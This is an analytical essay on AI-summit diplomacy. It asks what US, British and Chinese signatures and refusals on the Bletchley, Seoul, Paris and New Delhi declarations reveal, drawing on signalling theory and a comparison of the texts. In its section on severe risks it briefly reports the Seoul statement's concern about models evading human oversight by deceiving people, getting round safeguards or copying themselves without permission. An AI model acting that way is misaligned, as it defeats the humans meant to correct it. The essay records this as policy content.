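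The official British account is open to doubt, though. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The Financial Times article quotes a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the text was too vague. Downing Street also gave a broader explanation, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), that the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

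Britain's refusal to sign raises the obvious suspicion that it followed the United States. Ethicists at the University of Oxford attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with Washington and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Before the summit, Bradley told Transformer that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that Britain had followed the United States, saying "This isn't about the US" in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

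Britain may have refused to sign because it thought the text was weak on security, because it wanted to stay close to Washington, or for both reasons. It is hard to tell from outside, and Twycross's letter does not help much, since a minister answering a parliamentary question will normally repeat the agreed line. But neither reason would show that Britain gave safety a low priority, since the first is a concern about danger and the second is about an alliance.

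### Critics who thought the statement too weak

Some critics outside government, who had no alliance with the United States to protect, made the safety case against the Paris statement more forcefully than Britain did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called on countries not to sign. CSIS reports that the institute considered the declaration extremely vague and unambitious. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said that ambiguous pledges were "a step backwards" for collaboration, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*.

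People worried about AI might prefer no signature to an empty one, probably because of what governments had promised at earlier summits. In Seoul, governments said they would work out the level at which risks from frontier AI become severe, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The leaked draft did not mention these thresholds or set out any plan for developing them, so a government that signed such a text would be helping to let the earlier promise lapse. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul.

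Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company, but he did not ask anyone to refuse the declaration. He wanted the next summit to do more about security risks, namely people using AI to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and powerful systems acting dangerously on their own. He also wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure these risks with outside evaluators.

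But Amodei's first point was that democratic countries must lead in AI and that authoritarian ones must not use it to gain military dominance. He asked for more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. So someone could find the Paris summit inadequate on both safety and national advantage. Amodei runs a company with an interest in both subjects, and he wasn't deciding whether a country should sign. Still, his statement is a reason not to sort everyone who disliked the Paris outcome into a safety camp and an advantage camp.

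None of this makes it likely that the United States refused because it wanted more on safety. No report suggests that it did, and the story about existential risk suggests the opposite. The objections from Britain and campaigners support a narrower conclusion, that those who rejected this text could hold very different attitudes to AI risk. Determining which attitude lay behind the American refusal requires other evidence.

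### The same administration in Paris and New Delhi

The New Delhi summit is close to a natural experiment because the US administration and its broad AI policy were the same as a year earlier.

The administration's public position had not softened. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and had helped write the administration's AI action plan. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He believed governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

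Kratsios also criticised several things that the United States had reportedly objected to in Paris. He said the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the project in the leaked Paris draft, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He called climate and equity ideological obsessions that become excuses for bureaucratic management. He didn't say these were the reasons for the refusal a year earlier. But he was speaking on the record for the White House, and the overlap makes the anonymous reports from Paris considerably more believable.

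Kratsios spent most of the rest of the speech promoting American AI. He told other governments that they could achieve "real AI sovereignty" by adopting the best available technology, much of it American, and keeping it under their own control. He announced new sources of finance for developing countries that wanted to import American AI, a scheme to include other countries' leading companies in export packages, and a new corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps. A summit declaration that encouraged widespread adoption of AI suited this programme well.

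The United States rejected global governance one day and appeared on a list of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers the next. The usual explanation is that the declaration did not amount to global governance. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks. It suggests that the endorsement might show some openness to such cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, notes that the text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and says this matches the administration's positions.

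The New Delhi text's lack of legal force does not fully explain why the United States signed it, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The relevant difference is probably what each text promoted. The New Delhi text emphasised voluntary measures led by industry. The Paris draft, by contrast, committed signatories to help start new United Nations processes, and the final version listed stronger coordination in international governance as a priority, so signing the statement would have meant supporting the kind of institution that Kratsios was attacking.

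The environment and inclusion seem less important in explaining the two American decisions. MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi Declaration acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, and that its seven themes include democratising AI resources and access for social empowerment. The Paris subjects were similar, yet the United States signed in New Delhi. Perhaps the administration could accept these subjects there because the text treated energy as a matter of efficiency and access as a matter of adoption. Or perhaps its objections to them in Paris were real but would not have stopped it from signing. Either way, international governance looks like the better explanation.

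One passage in the speech is awkward for this account. Kratsios told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. Critics of the New Delhi Declaration thought it was largely symbolic. Dawn reported that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and that some found it too generic to protect the public. Kratsios may have thought that encouraging adoption was a practical purpose. But if he meant his remark strictly, the administration needed a positive reason to sign, beyond the text being inoffensive.

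The United States may have had a reason outside the text to sign the New Delhi declaration. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure supplies of chips and counter Chinese AI efforts. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described this as a significant warming of relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing the host's declaration in the same week would have been rude at the least. Worldcrunch also noted that the Paris statement was the first international document of Trump's new term, so the United States could announce a new foreign policy by refusing to sign it, in a way it could not in New Delhi.

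The host and the diplomatic situation also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. But the administration said much the same things about safety and global governance in both cities, and it signed only one of the two declarations.

### China and the Seoul Ministerial Statement

There is much less evidence about why China refused to sign in Seoul. No public Chinese explanation is known, and neither the UK Government nor press reports such as the one in The Independent gave a reason. There are also no anonymous accounts of the negotiations like those from Paris. The explanations below are therefore possibilities inferred from the statement's terms and how the hosts had arranged the summit.

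The most direct possible explanation is the content of the statement. Ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk and on guidelines for testing and evaluating models, which was more specific than the agreement at Bletchley, where governments had mainly agreed to study the dangers together. The new agreement was also likely to matter more to China, which builds frontier models, than to most other participants. The countries named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines, which could endorse thresholds for such models without expecting them to apply to any of their own. Chinese officials may have worried that common tests would reveal what Chinese systems could do, or that thresholds written largely by American and British experts would later become a standard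 for judging Chinese companies.

That would not make the statement onerous. It set no thresholds itself, and the United States accepted it despite having more frontier companies than China. But the United States could expect a large role in writing the tests.

A second candidate is the network of AI safety institutes that the leaders had agreed on the day before. CSIS regarded the network as one of the summit's main achievements and described the growth of such institutes among "advanced democratic countries". The United States was a leading organiser of the network. According to the Korea Economic Institute, a research organisation in Washington, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo timed the release of a strategy for the American institute to the summit's first day, with plans to convene the network in San Francisco later that year.

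China had no counterpart institute at the time and was not part of the network. If Chinese officials expected the network to do most of the testing, supporting the ministerial statement meant supporting a project that their main rival was organising and in which they had no part. A government that cared a good deal about severe risks could still reasonably object to this. A government could also raise the objection as an excuse, and outside observers cannot tell the two apart.

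The third possible explanation is China's exclusion from the leaders' session. According to MLex, the ministers pledged to implement the themes of the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders had already agreed. At Bletchley the wider meeting came first, so China joined the main declaration before the smaller group agreed its own text. In Seoul, China would have been helping to carry out a programme that other governments had settled without it.

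Exclusion from the leaders' text can't be the whole explanation, because India, Saudi Arabia and many other countries that were not part of that text signed the ministerial statement the next day. Exclusion would have to matter more to China than to them. That is plausible for a country that sees itself as one of the two leading AI powers, but nobody has produced evidence that exclusion determined China's decision not to sign.

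China's later signatures fit the second and third candidates fairly well. The Paris statement supported work at the United Nations, where China has a full seat, and the New Delhi text emphasised voluntary measures. Neither followed from a leaders' text that excluded China, and neither involved China joining an American-led testing effort. But the signatures also fit the first candidate, since neither text continued the Seoul work on severe-risk thresholds in a way that would have made new demands of China. The public record gives no good reason to choose one candidate with confidence.

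What the refusal shows about China's priorities depends on the reason for it. If China refused because it would not accept shared limits on its own models, that is some evidence that it put advantage ahead of restraint. A refusal over the network or the leaders' session would instead be evidence about whom it was willing to work with.

### Whether an objection to global governance reveals a ranking

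Critics of this view can accept that the United States disliked the wording and the forum in Paris and still think its priorities influenced its decision. Rival countries that want to hold back together need to agree on what each will do and be able to check that the other is doing it. A government that rejects every such arrangement is rejecting the means of mutual restraint. If it preferred restraint on both sides to keeping its lead, it would presumably look for a better arrangement instead of denouncing the whole idea.

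Much of the support for this reply comes from Kratsios's speech. He described the American action plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race" and complained that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He was objecting to caution as a goal as well as to the institutions that might pursue it. For the Paris summit, the University of Arizona similarly links Vance's resistance to foreign regulation with Trump's January 2025 order on enhancing American dominance in AI.

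The administration has also shown that it will organise declarations when it likes their purpose. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 other countries signed a joint statement there with the United States. So the administration does not object to multilateral texts as such, and at least part of its objection in Paris was probably to the purpose of the governance.

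Still, the reply is weaker than it seems, because mutual restraint does not have to go through the United Nations or a summit of a hundred countries. The United States and China could agree on tests or limits between themselves, as rivals have done with nuclear weapons, and Kratsios's complaints about bureaucracy and centralised control would hardly apply to such a deal. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued after Paris that cooperation limited to the security of the most advanced models would threaten Vance's programme less than broad regulation would, and should win American support more easily. The administration also took some part in the wider discussion. Tanner and colleagues record that it sent a White House adviser to the first session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, though only at working level.

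However, it was Ó hÉigeartaigh who raised the possibility of a narrow deal with China, and neither Vance nor Kratsios proposed one in his summit speech. On balance, the reply succeeds against the strongest form of the text-and-forum view, which holds that American priorities had nothing to do with the refusal. An administration that put shared restraint first would be unlikely to talk about safety the way Kratsios did. But he spoke at a summit whose declaration his government endorsed, so the evidence about American priorities comes from his speech. The signature would have suggested quite different priorities.

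## The view that signatures are about diplomatic standing

A government can gain from signing a summit declaration whatever it thinks of the text. It looks cooperative, pleases the host, and doesn't have to explain its absence from the list. On this view, these gains are the main reason governments sign, so the lists of signatories show a good deal about diplomacy but almost nothing about how governments rank safety against advantage.

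The New Delhi Declaration is the best example. More than eighty countries signed it, and they are unlikely to all rank safety and advantage in the same order. If they don't, governments with opposite rankings signed the same text, so a signature doesn't show which ranking a government holds. Economists have studied when choices like this reveal preferences.

### How cheap talk works

Cheap talk carries no penalty, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows her ability, but the firm doesn't. In the first example, Sally would find the undemanding job boring if she were able and the demanding one stressful if she were less able. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can believe her.

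In their second example, the demanding job pays better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability and will claim to be able either way. The firm would hear the same claim from an able Sally and a less able one, so the claim gives it no reason to change its mind. Making a claim does not in itself harm Sally in either example, but in the second she wants the firm to believe she is able whether or not she is.

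Most real situations fall somewhere between these two, and Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models them. A sender who knows some fact, represented as a point on a scale, sends a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The sender may want a somewhat different response from the one that would suit the receiver. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in. Under some further assumptions, messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

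In a simple numerical version applied to summits, a government's concern for shared safety is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants observers to believe its concern is *t* + *b*, where *b* is the amount by which it wants to exaggerate. It can only sign or not sign, and observers assume its concern is the average among governments that make the same choice.

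Governments whose concern is above some level *a* sign, and those below it don't. Observers will estimate the concern of non-signers at *a*/2 and that of signers at (1 + *a*)/2. A borderline government, whose concern is *a*, must be indifferent between these two estimates. It would most like observers to believe its concern is *a* + *b*, so *a* + *b* must be halfway between them, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

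If *b* is 0.1, governments with a concern above 0.3 sign, and observers estimate the average signer's concern at 0.65, up from 0.5 before the summit. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the borderline falls to zero, so every government signs and the observers' estimate stays at 0.5. The positioning view can therefore be right even if governments care about safety, as long as they want a reputation for responsibility badly enough that almost all of them would sign.

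Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reaches a similar result for states that join international bodies. In Martin's model, reliable states gain enough from cooperation to keep their word if breaking it brings some punishment, while unreliable states will break it anyway. If joining requires no sacrifice up front, both kinds join and other states can't tell them apart. Requiring a moderate sacrifice separates them, because only the reliable ones will make it. If the sacrifice is too large, no state joins.

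Countries have to meet almost no conditions before signing a summit declaration. China did not have to submit a model for testing before it signed in Paris, and the United States did not have to give up any export controls before it signed in New Delhi. Both could expect some goodwill for signing.

### China's campaign for a larger role

The positioning view is most persuasive for China, which began its own diplomatic campaign on AI before the first summit. President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. He announced it at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

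Much of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) concerns who may develop AI and who makes the rules for it. It calls for equal rights for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, and for a greater voice for developing countries. It supports discussions at the United Nations about setting up an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, presumably meaning American chip controls, and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. China could soon have made the complaint about exclusive groups against the summits, where the United States and its allies twice agreed a separate text without China.

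Chinese officials presented their signature in Paris in similar terms. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from China's state broadcaster, reports a foreign ministry briefing the day after the summit. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China prioritised AI safety, but he also spoke about helping developing countries and promoting open-source AI. He objected to governments politicising trade and technology on the pretext of national security.

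China's ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, used China's signature on the Paris statement to argue for trusting Chinese technology. South Korean ministries and companies were restricting a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they worried about data security. The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* describes a social media post in which Dai pointed out that China, South Korea and France had all signed the statement. He also called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development.

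China published its own AI plan in July 2025, the same month as the American action plan. Most of the thirteen points in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) are about spreading AI through infrastructure, data, uses in industry, and training for poorer countries. One point covers safety and proposes risk assessments, a system for testing models, and shared information about threats and emergencies. The plan makes the United Nations the "main channel" for governing digital technology and backs the two UN projects that appeared in the leaked Paris draft. China had wanted a UN institution for AI since 2023, so signing in Paris advanced a policy it already had.

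Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation at the event where he presented the plan. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is headquartered in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The magazine India's World reports that WAICO has a council and a secretariat and works on training, technical standards, open-source AI and coordination with the UN. No Western country is a founding member.

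Xi called the organisation an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same audience that it was a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, and he was probably right. China has sought a larger role for itself and for developing countries throughout the period in which it declined one summit text and signed three, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its priorities changed between Seoul and Paris.

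### Influence, safety or both

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, makes a strong case that China wants influence. He argues that it is trying to shape the rules of AI to suit a state-controlled system, much as the United States once shaped the rules of the internet to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. He expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not yet backed WAICO, and many did two months later. But a government can join for the training without adopting China's views on state control, and Basu thought that most developing countries wanted to deal with several powers at once.

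In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the think tank, gives a less dramatic account. She thinks WAICO mostly packages work that China was already doing with individual countries, and that little is known about its funding or how it will operate. In her view, it may help China more by giving it a standing constituency at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI than by setting principles. This would still give China influence, though of a more commercial than ideological kind.

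There is also some evidence that China is concerned about safety. The 2023 initiative called for human control of AI and risk-based testing, so Chinese officials did not add these ideas later to please a summit host. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems when he announced WAICO, and that China opposes creating a superintelligent system beyond human control. It adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A party that wants to control everything important in its country has its own reason to fear a machine nobody can control, so this concern may well be sincere.

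These are also statements, and a government that cared only about influence would have made them too. What China does at home is better evidence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the emergence of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. If China used WAICO to press its own companies to test more strictly, it would be hard to explain that as only a bid for diplomatic standing.

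China has at least made a stronger commitment to WAICO than to any summit declaration. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that its legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* says that China was the first to do so of the 38 founding members at the time. Ratification can matter a good deal. Martin cites a study by Yoram Haftel in which foreign investment responded to investor-protection treaties that both countries had ratified, but not to those they had only signed.

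However, a government's sacrifices for something are evidence only that it wants that thing. China has shown that it wants this organisation to exist, to be based in Shanghai and to include many developing countries. The organisation's published aims would not oblige China to slow its own developers down, so it is about as uncertain as before the ratification how China ranks safety against advantage. China most likely wants both influence and some kinds of safety, but its diplomacy is much clearer evidence that it wants influence.

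### What the hosts want

Hosts have their own reasons to make signing easy, since a long list of signatories makes a summit look successful, especially if it includes both the United States and China. The British government put the two countries' presence at the centre of its announcement at Bletchley, and before the New Delhi Declaration came out, India's technology minister was predicting how many countries would sign it.

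A host can attract more signatories by broadening the summit's agenda. Velasco and colleagues expected a summit that also covered the benefits of AI to attract more participants than one about risks alone. They warned that a still broader agenda, like the French one, could lead the summit series into general arguments about technology and make cooperation harder. They also pointed out that a host's personal involvement raises a summit's prestige, which its negotiators can use to obtain real commitments. A host therefore has some choice about whether to use its prestige to seek stronger commitments or more signatories.

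Removing whatever the most reluctant government dislikes lets that government sign, but it can also weaken the promises and makes the other governments' signatures less informative. Martin finds the same dilemma in the design of institutions. If members demand too little for entry, they admit states that will not keep their word, but if they demand too much, they keep out states that would.

The New Delhi text is consistent with a host that wanted everyone to sign. Fortune reported that it came out late on a Saturday, when most people had expected it on Friday, with both the United States and China among its endorsers and few details about implementation. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that many risks participants had discussed urgently in the corridors, including loss of control, "didn't make it to the official outcome". But the delay could have had many causes, and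 India wanted a summit about development from the start, so it may not have planned to write much about risk or needed to soften the text to win signatures.

France is a clearer exception. It published its statement even though the United States refused to sign and the US objections appear to have been known before the summit began. If France had cared only about the length and prestige of the list of signatories, it would presumably have changed more of the wording to keep the country with the most advanced AI. So hosts care about what their texts contain, and a signature can't be entirely a favour to the host.

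### If signing were free, everyone would sign

Under the cheap-talk model, no government refuses to sign when all of them gain from signing. But China declined in Seoul, and the United States and Britain declined in Paris. Each must have expected some harm from signing or some benefit from refusing. This is a serious problem for the claim that the lists of signatories contain no information at all.

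A defender of the positioning view can reply that refusing to sign is also a way to gain standing, but with a different audience. The Trump administration may have wanted to show American voters and technology companies that it had broken with Biden's policy, and refusing in front of the world's press did that very well. This is plausible for Paris, but it makes the view much harder to test. If signing is a bid for one audience's goodwill and refusing is a bid for another's, the view could explain any list of signatories.

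The reply is less convincing for China in Seoul. If China mainly wanted to be seen as a cooperative power and a friend of developing countries, signing the Seoul Ministerial Statement would have been an easy way to show this, since Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it. China gained no obvious credit with them by not signing, and it didn't use its absence to make a public point, as the United States arguably did in Paris. Perhaps it objected to endorsing a programme that an "exclusive group" had settled the day before. If so, it was judging the text and the forum, and standing was only part of the reason.

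A government may refuse to sign because it objects to a text's language on multilateralism or because a rival runs the testing network, so these refusals do not show that signatures reveal how governments rank safety. They do show that some governments cared about something in the texts. Diplomatic positioning therefore best explains why a government signs when it has no particular objection. This explanation fits New Delhi better than Seoul.

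### Promises that become costly later

A government that gives up nothing by making a statement may still suffer for going back on it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

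Some people have hoped AI diplomacy would work this way. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2019 prediction by AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe that international forums could let participants "signal sincere commitment" to shared and beneficial AI. If signing a declaration constrains what a government can do later, a government that plans to race ahead has a reason not to sign. A signature is then evidence of a government's plans, even if signing required no immediate sacrifice.

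For this to happen, an audience has to notice that a government has broken its promise, and it has to care. The wording of the declarations makes a broken promise hard to notice, because very few actions would clearly breach a resolution to cooperate "as appropriate" or a statement taking note of a voluntary scheme.

The easiest promise to check was the plan made in Seoul to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit. Campaigners complained when the draft for Paris left the subject out, but they were criticising a text written by France. It was also hard to blame the United States or China. China had never signed the Seoul statement. The United States had signed it under Biden, and the promise could hardly embarrass Trump, who had just replaced him.

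Trump's own signature in New Delhi could in principle constrain him, since he would be the one breaking the commitment. Xi is in a similar position with all three of China's signatures, because he has been in power throughout. Political scientists often argue that democratic leaders can bind themselves more easily, since voters and a free press can punish them. By that argument, China's signatures would constrain it less at home, though it could still lose credibility with the developing countries it says it speaks for.

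Britain is a better example of a country that was expected to sign and could lose standing if it didn't. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, who warned that by refusing to sign in Paris the government risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. CGTN had every reason to repeat this criticism. Still, Britain had that credibility to lose only because it had founded the summits and signed the earlier texts. The criticism did not make Britain sign, so it could evidently tolerate the risk to its reputation.

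## What the declarations said about severe risks

The declarations differ a good deal in how much they address safety, and refusing to sign one can be a rejection of safety only if the text addresses it. People who think priorities changed often treat a refusal to sign as a rejection of safety. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, for example, concluded that the American and British refusals in Paris "suggest stark changes in the narrative on AI safety".

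The table compares the four declarations that both governments could sign on five questions. Three concern severe risks, and the other two concern global governance and social aims, which reportedly deterred the United States from signing in Paris.

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
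| Who signed | US and China | US only | China only | US and China |
| Catastrophic or severe harm? | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes: "severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Loss of human control? | Yes: "unintended issues of control" | Yes: models that could "evade human oversight" | No | No |
| Thresholds, testing or outside evaluation? | Testing, but no thresholds | All three | No, though it notes earlier voluntary commitments | Barely: a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
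| UN or other global governance? | Partly: "existing international fora" | Partly: "multilateral discussion" | Yes: a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No: cooperation "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Social or environmental aims? | Yes: human rights, development, climate | Yes: the same, plus diversity and energy use | Yes: its main subject | Yes, but narrower: access, skills, energy efficiency |

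### From naming the dangers to measuring them

At Bletchley, governments mostly agreed on what the dangers were. In the declaration, published by the UK Government, they accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, because people might deliberately misuse them or because the models might act in ways their makers never intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

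They were much vaguer about what to do. They said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of powerful systems, which included testing them. Governments would study the risks together but write their own policies. The signatories also recognised the importance of "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so a government that cared mainly about growth could sign comfortably. The declaration does not mention submitting models to anyone, although CSIS summarised it as calling on developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing.

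The Seoul ministers were more specific. Their statement, reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes two abilities that could make a model's risks severe. The first is giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Evaluators can try to test for these abilities, whereas "catastrophic harm" is too general to test for.

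The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe if nobody had added safeguards. To set one, governments would have to choose a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a nerve agent, then agree how to measure it and what result would be too high. In the UK Government's announcement, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would work together on where the risks became severe.

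Countries can hardly agree on when to hold back until they share some idea of what would be too dangerous, so the Seoul statement came closest of the four declarations to mutual restraint. The ministers also saw a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed in their countries. They planned to share evaluation data and write testing guidelines together, through their AI safety institutes or other suitable bodies.

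But the statement did not commit anyone to hold a model back. The ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds, and they did not say what a government should do if a model crossed one. The safety frameworks they described were for "commercially or publicly available" models, so a system an army built for its own use could fall outside them. China could have signed without slowing its developers, although it would have accepted more in principle than it had at Bletchley.

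### How little Paris and New Delhi had on safety

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories said the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for improving cooperation on AI safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", presumably misinformation and similar problems, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

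Participants were more definite about the United Nations. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the version that EU governments received three days before the summit, which still had the leaked draft's commitment "to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" and a scientific panel. Participants also wanted a "global reflection" on AI that covered safety along with sustainable development, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and other subjects.

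A footnote to that version limits the statement to civil uses of AI and describes this as the approach of the earlier summits too. Military AI is one of the areas where the United States and China have the most reason to fear each other and to want a lead. A government could therefore support every summit declaration without giving up anything in the competition over military AI.

The New Delhi Declaration has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI". According to the copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, it describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as essential for building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. It says that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, but does not say what these are. It supports voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

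They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, described the platform as the summit's only concrete progress on the standards and evaluations discussed at earlier summits, and noted that it had not yet launched publicly. Shared benchmarks could help developers test models for dangerous abilities, but nobody agreed in New Delhi to run such tests or to act on the results.

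The word "risk" and its variants occur nearly twenty times in the Bletchley Declaration and just over twenty times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. "Risk" occurs once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't use the words "safe" or "safety" either. The texts differ in length, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in mentions of risk.

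### Rights, development and the environment

Bletchley and Paris each dealt with both safety and social causes. At Bletchley, governments wanted AI to help with climate, biodiversity and the Sustainable Development Goals. They also wanted to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms" and help developing countries build AI capacity. In Seoul, ministers devoted a section of their statement to inclusivity and encouraged companies to use low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres.

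China signed the Bletchley Declaration with all of this in it, and Biden's administration signed both. So social and environmental aims did not always deter either government. China had already accepted a text that mentioned human rights, so a similar mention is unlikely to have been enough to make it refuse to sign in Seoul six months later. China might well have disliked the Seoul leaders' promise to promote "democratic values", but that phrase was not in the ministers' statement, which was the one China could have signed.

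Comparing the Paris and New Delhi declarations gives a better idea of what the Trump administration would accept than the Biden administration's signatures do. Both texts cover access to AI and its demand for energy, but the New Delhi text does not contain "inclusive", "sustainable" or "diversity", words that the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. DGA Group pointed out that "inclusivity" was missing even though it had been a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech.

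The overlap in subjects may therefore understate how much the environment and inclusion mattered to the American decisions. Perhaps the administration could accept a plan to spread AI to poorer countries if it wasn't described as inclusive. But the later text also left out the United Nations, human rights and the Paris text's priority of "avoiding market concentration", which can't have appealed much to a government that was defending large American technology companies. With so many differences, comparing the texts cannot show which difference mattered most.

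### Which government refused a safety text

Of the four declarations, China declined the one with the most specific safety content, while the United States declined one with very little. This fits poorly with the claim that the two governments switched positions on safety, with the United States abandoning it and China taking it up. If declining to sign meant rejecting safety, China's refusal would be stronger evidence of that than the American one. China's later signature in Paris would not offset its refusal, because the Paris text contained hardly any safety content.

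To conclude from signatures alone that the US and China had swapped positions, one would want to see both governments reverse their answers to similar safety texts. That has not happened at the summits. The Trump administration has never had to decide whether to sign anything like the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul statement, and China has not had to decide again since 2024.

The evidence on each country is narrower than the story of a swap suggests. Under Biden, the United States signed two texts that said a lot about severe risks. Under Trump, it refused one text and signed another. Neither mentioned catastrophic harm or loss of control, so those subjects cannot explain why it treated the two texts differently. The Trump administration's speeches and policies suggest that it may well have cared less about shared safety than Biden's did. But it did not reject a serious proposal on severe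 risks in Paris, because the Paris statement did not contain one.

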